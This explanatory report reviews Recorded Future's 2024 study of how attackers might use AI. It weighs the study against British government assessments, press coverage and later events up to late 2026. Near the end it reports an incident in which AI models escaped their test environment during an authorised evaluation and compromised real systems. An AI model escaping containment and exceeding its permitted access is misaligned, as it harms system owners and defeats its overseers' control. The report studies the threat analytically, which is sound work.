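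Google also found a server running a reconnaissance system that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. In the 2024 image test, people were still needed to sort and interpret what AI had extracted. Software can do more of this work for stolen passwords because it can test whether each one works. It is harder to check whether a model has correctly understood a photograph of a control room, so human analysis has probably remained more important there.

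The small number of documented cases involving images is only weak evidence that attackers are not using them. Malware leaves traces on a victim's computer, and an AI company can inspect suspicious activity on its own service. But neither the victim nor an AI company is likely to notice if an attacker downloads a public photo and examines it with a model on a private machine.

### Reviewing public images

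Organisations are unlikely to detect this kind of research, so they have to act before it happens. Insikt Group advised them to review public images and videos of sensitive equipment and facilities and remove revealing material, especially in critical infrastructure and sectors such as defence, government, energy, manufacturing and transport.

An energy company could check photos before publishing them and crop out equipment labels, control screens and network diagrams. It would also need to check what its suppliers publish, since an equipment maker may show off a new installation. Older pictures are harder to deal with because other people may have copied them, and a company usually has no control over aerial imagery. Removing a photo can slow an attacker's research, but the equipment still needs to be secure in case the attacker already has a copy.

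## How was the report read, and how strong is its evidence?

Insikt Group's tests are good evidence that each of the four uses of AI was possible in early 2024, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped. The tests did not cover finding software flaws or running whole intrusions, where AI has since advanced greatly. Some press coverage overstated the findings.

### Press coverage

The Hacker News opened its article by saying that language models could help malware get past YARA rules. It mentioned deepfakes and influence operations later, in one sentence, and left out that Recorded Future considered them the most likely uses in 2024. A reader could easily have concluded that malware was the main worry.

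The article also made the malware test sound more successful than it was. It reported that the researchers had asked for working, error-free code but left out that the models struggled to produce it, which the press release in Cybersecurity Asia mentioned. Still, The Hacker News had spoken to an Insikt Group analyst and gave technical details missing from the press release, so it is the most useful of the early articles for that one test.

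FutureCIO's *Study warns against malicious use cases of AI in 2024* gave the forecast in its first sentence but left out most of the qualifications. It said attackers could use short public clips for live cloning as well as ordinary deepfakes, although the press release said live cloning would almost certainly require them to get past a consent check first. It also said AI could already cut the cost of content a hundredfold, which Recorded Future had only forecast.

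Williams, writing for SecurityBrief UK, called the findings frightening but kept more of the qualifications, including the faulty code and the human work on imitation websites. Williams left out the ranking and the need for people to analyse what AI extracted from images.

A search for the study's title turns up news stories and company pages but no independent critique. The best outside checks are therefore two British assessments of similar questions, one from two months before the study and one from three months after.

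### Two British assessments

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic work. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, estimates how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years, on a scale that rises from "minimal" to "moderate" to "uplift" to "significant uplift".

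| Attacker | Help with reconnaissance | Help with social engineering and passwords | Help with malware and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable states | Moderate | Plain uplift | A realistic possibility of some |
| Other capable states, their commercial suppliers, organised crime | Moderate | Plain uplift | Minimal |
| Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists | Plain uplift | Significant, but from a low base | Moderate, but from a low base |

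Social engineering means manipulating people into doing something or giving away information, so it includes impersonating executives.

Mercer and Watson (2024) examined a narrower question in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They asked whether AI could, on its own, create new malware that exploits unknown flaws and evades the best defences. They concluded that it could not yet, because the models had been trained on few examples of sophisticated malware and reasoned too poorly to balance stealth against function. They expected AI to have a greater effect on reconnaissance and personalised phishing.

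Both assessments predicted that AI would help more with deceiving people than with malware, which supports one half of Recorded Future's forecast. Neither covered the other half, influence operations. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because Mercer and Watson cite the NCSC several times.

Assessments differ on how much beginners would gain. The NCSC rates the malware uplift for novices as moderate in its table, but writes in its text that any limited uplift would probably go only to already capable attackers. Mercer and Watson thought a chatbot could lower the barrier for beginners by acting as both teacher and assistant, although the quality of its code depended on the user's expertise. These views may be compatible, because a beginner can improve a great deal and still write malware too weak to threaten a bank.

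The NCSC also said that AI could generate malware that evades current security filters only if someone trained it on good exploit data, which perhaps only the most capable states had. Two months later, Insikt Group evaded detection rules with a model it had not trained. The two findings are consistent because changing known malware to defeat a simple text pattern is much easier than creating malware that escapes a complete security product.

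Mercer and Watson's main field evidence was that detections of novel malware had not noticeably increased since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This is weak evidence about AI's overall effect on attackers. They note that 75 per cent of the intrusions detected in the previous year involved no malware, so a count of new malware would miss any help AI gave with those.

### Possible, effective or in use?

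Goldstein and Sastry distinguish three stages (plausibility, performance and observed use) that help to sort the evidence on Insikt Group's tasks. Performance includes reliability and cost compared with the alternatives, while observed use covers who is misusing a system, for what, and how often. The last column of the table draws on later cases.

| Task | Plausibility in early 2024 | Performance | Observed use |
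|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating executives | Demonstrated for recordings | Short clips were enough, but open-source tools were probably too slow for live calls | Several large frauds, some still only alleged |
| Influence content | Demonstrated for articles and choice of pictures | A forecast of much cheaper content; believable templates needed human work | Many campaigns, often with small audiences |
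| Altering malware | Demonstrated against simple rules | Lower detection rates, but code often broke | Some AI-assisted malware, mostly with familiar methods |
| Reconnaissance from images | Demonstrated for locating sites and identifying equipment | Analysts had to interpret the results | Few documented cases involving images |

The evidence is strongest for impersonation, because criminals have used it to steal large sums. It is weakest for image reconnaissance.

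Evidence of use is also limited to what investigators can see. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers were making "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. But if attackers moved to downloaded models, where their use is harder to observe, misuse could appear to fall while it was rising.

### What a measure of uplift would need

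Measuring uplift requires the full cost of the work as well as success rates with and without AI. In an invented example, two similar groups of analysts each receive 100 photos of bakeries and have to name the town where each was taken. One group works without AI for ten hours, gets 50 right and leaves the rest blank. The other uses AI, spends two hours and gets 60 right. If an hour of work costs $50 and the model costs $20, each correct answer costs $10 without AI and $2 with it.

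However, the second group also has 40 wrong answers that look as convincing as the right ones. If finding and removing them takes another four hours, each correct answer costs about $5.30, and the saving from using AI falls from 80 per cent to just under half.

Tests of how much AI helps attackers should give the comparison group the tools that attackers already use. Mercer and Watson describe an experiment from April 2024 in which AI agents built on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the software flaws that researchers gave them. The agents could search the web, and a later critic found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, so the agents may have looked up the answers. A group of people with a search engine and no AI would have shown how much the model added.

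Predicting harm takes more than a good measurement of uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers also need to estimate how often attackers will use a capability and how much damage they will do with it. They tested three leading models of the time on 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models agreed to answer at least 90 per cent of them and were correct on between 33 and 55 per cent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate because the help mostly sped up known techniques and the user still needed technical knowledge.

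Their best example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. An industry group did see phishing drop suddenly after a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that a lack of web addresses limited scammers more than poor writing did, although slow adoption of AI could also explain why reports didn't rise notably. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because anyone who replies to one is likely to be easy to fool. A test of how polished AI-written emails are could therefore measure something of little value to scammers.

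Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the counterargument that testing many capabilities gives an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will become dangerous. This is also the best argument for Insikt Group's study. Slow live cloning and faulty code limited attackers in 2024, and both have since become smaller obstacles. The study was more useful to companies as a list of things to prepare for than as a measure of the size of the risk.

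### The vendor's interest

Recorded Future sells protection against the kinds of threats it studies. Six weeks before the report came out, Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, observed that real AI threats can be hard to separate from hype when security vendors drive the discussion. In a later briefing on the website of Belgium's cyber agency, Recorded Future (2025) first discussed attackers' use of AI, then defenders who have too much data and too few people, and finally AI for threat intelligence, which is the company's own business.

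But the same briefing also described criminals' failures. Someone who asked the chatbot Grok for help with attacks that flood websites with traffic got an invented list of suppliers. Another attempt to use AI failed to encrypt or wipe files effectively. The company concluded that "skilled humans are still required to complete operations", which suggests that it wasn't only trying to frighten its customers.

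Outside researchers often lack data on real attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call for closer work with industry because, without such data, researchers may study theoretical dangers instead of practical ones. Recorded Future has this data. Its *Emerging AI Threats*, for example, describes China-linked operators spreading deepfake videos of politicians in the Philippines and Canada. The company's opinion on what attackers are likely to do therefore deserves more weight than the tests alone would justify.

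Recorded Future's commercial interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as that costs fell a hundredfold or that open-source models were nearly as good as the best. It may also affect which threats Insikt Group studies. It gives less reason to doubt the limits that the company published for all four tasks, or its assurance that complex detection rules would remain reliable, because neither makes the threat look bigger.

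The NCSC, which does not sell threat intelligence, still expected AI to help more with deception than with malware. Working for a vendor does not always lead people to exaggerate either, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda both worked for Cisco, which also sells security products.

### Finding flaws and running intrusions

Insikt Group's choice of other tasks in March 2024 was reasonable. Mercer and Watson concluded three months later that AI could not yet find and exploit new flaws by itself, and the NCSC thought the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

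By 2026, AI was finding flaws in large numbers. Recorded Future's report on the first half of that year cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found them. Earlier testing with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model, so the comparison is not exact, but a twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss. In June, new entries in the US National Vulnerability Database were 43 per cent above the average for the previous six months.

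More known flaws do not necessarily lead to more attacks, because attackers need flaws that work reliably and give access to worthwhile targets. Recorded Future therefore expects only a small proportion of the new discoveries to become a threat. Insikt Group counted 215 flaws that attackers actively exploited in the first half of 2026, up 34 per cent from a year earlier, but that figure does not show how many of the attackers used AI. About a quarter of the flaws dated from before 2025, so attacks on them did not depend on new discoveries.

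How quickly attackers exploit flaws may matter more. For 81 of the 215 flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came before the flaw appeared in the database or within a week afterwards. If AI helps attackers write exploits faster, companies that take a month to install updates will be exposed more often.

AI can now also carry out intrusions. Cisco Talos reports a July 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), in which AI models escaped their test environment and compromised real systems during an authorised evaluation with relaxed safeguards.

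Criminals have started to use AI agents too. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally made these frameworks to help red teams test defences, but attackers are now using them.

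*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said the rise began in September and linked it partly to cheap open models. (Martin writes for The Record, a news site that Recorded Future owns.) The agency added that none of the weaknesses attackers used were new and that the tools gave them no new capability. In the terms used earlier, the rise is mainly volume uplift.

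Only three weeks earlier, British officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses that companies had failed to fix. In that case, attacks using the newly discovered flaws may still come.

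Forecasts of autonomous attacks have quickly become outdated. In a follow-up to its 2024 assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Google reported a fully automated intrusion in November 2026, although it is debatable whether the attack was advanced. The NCSC now looks ahead to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), and on 1 December it published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Recorded Future's ranking for 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a company should defend against first at the end of 2026.
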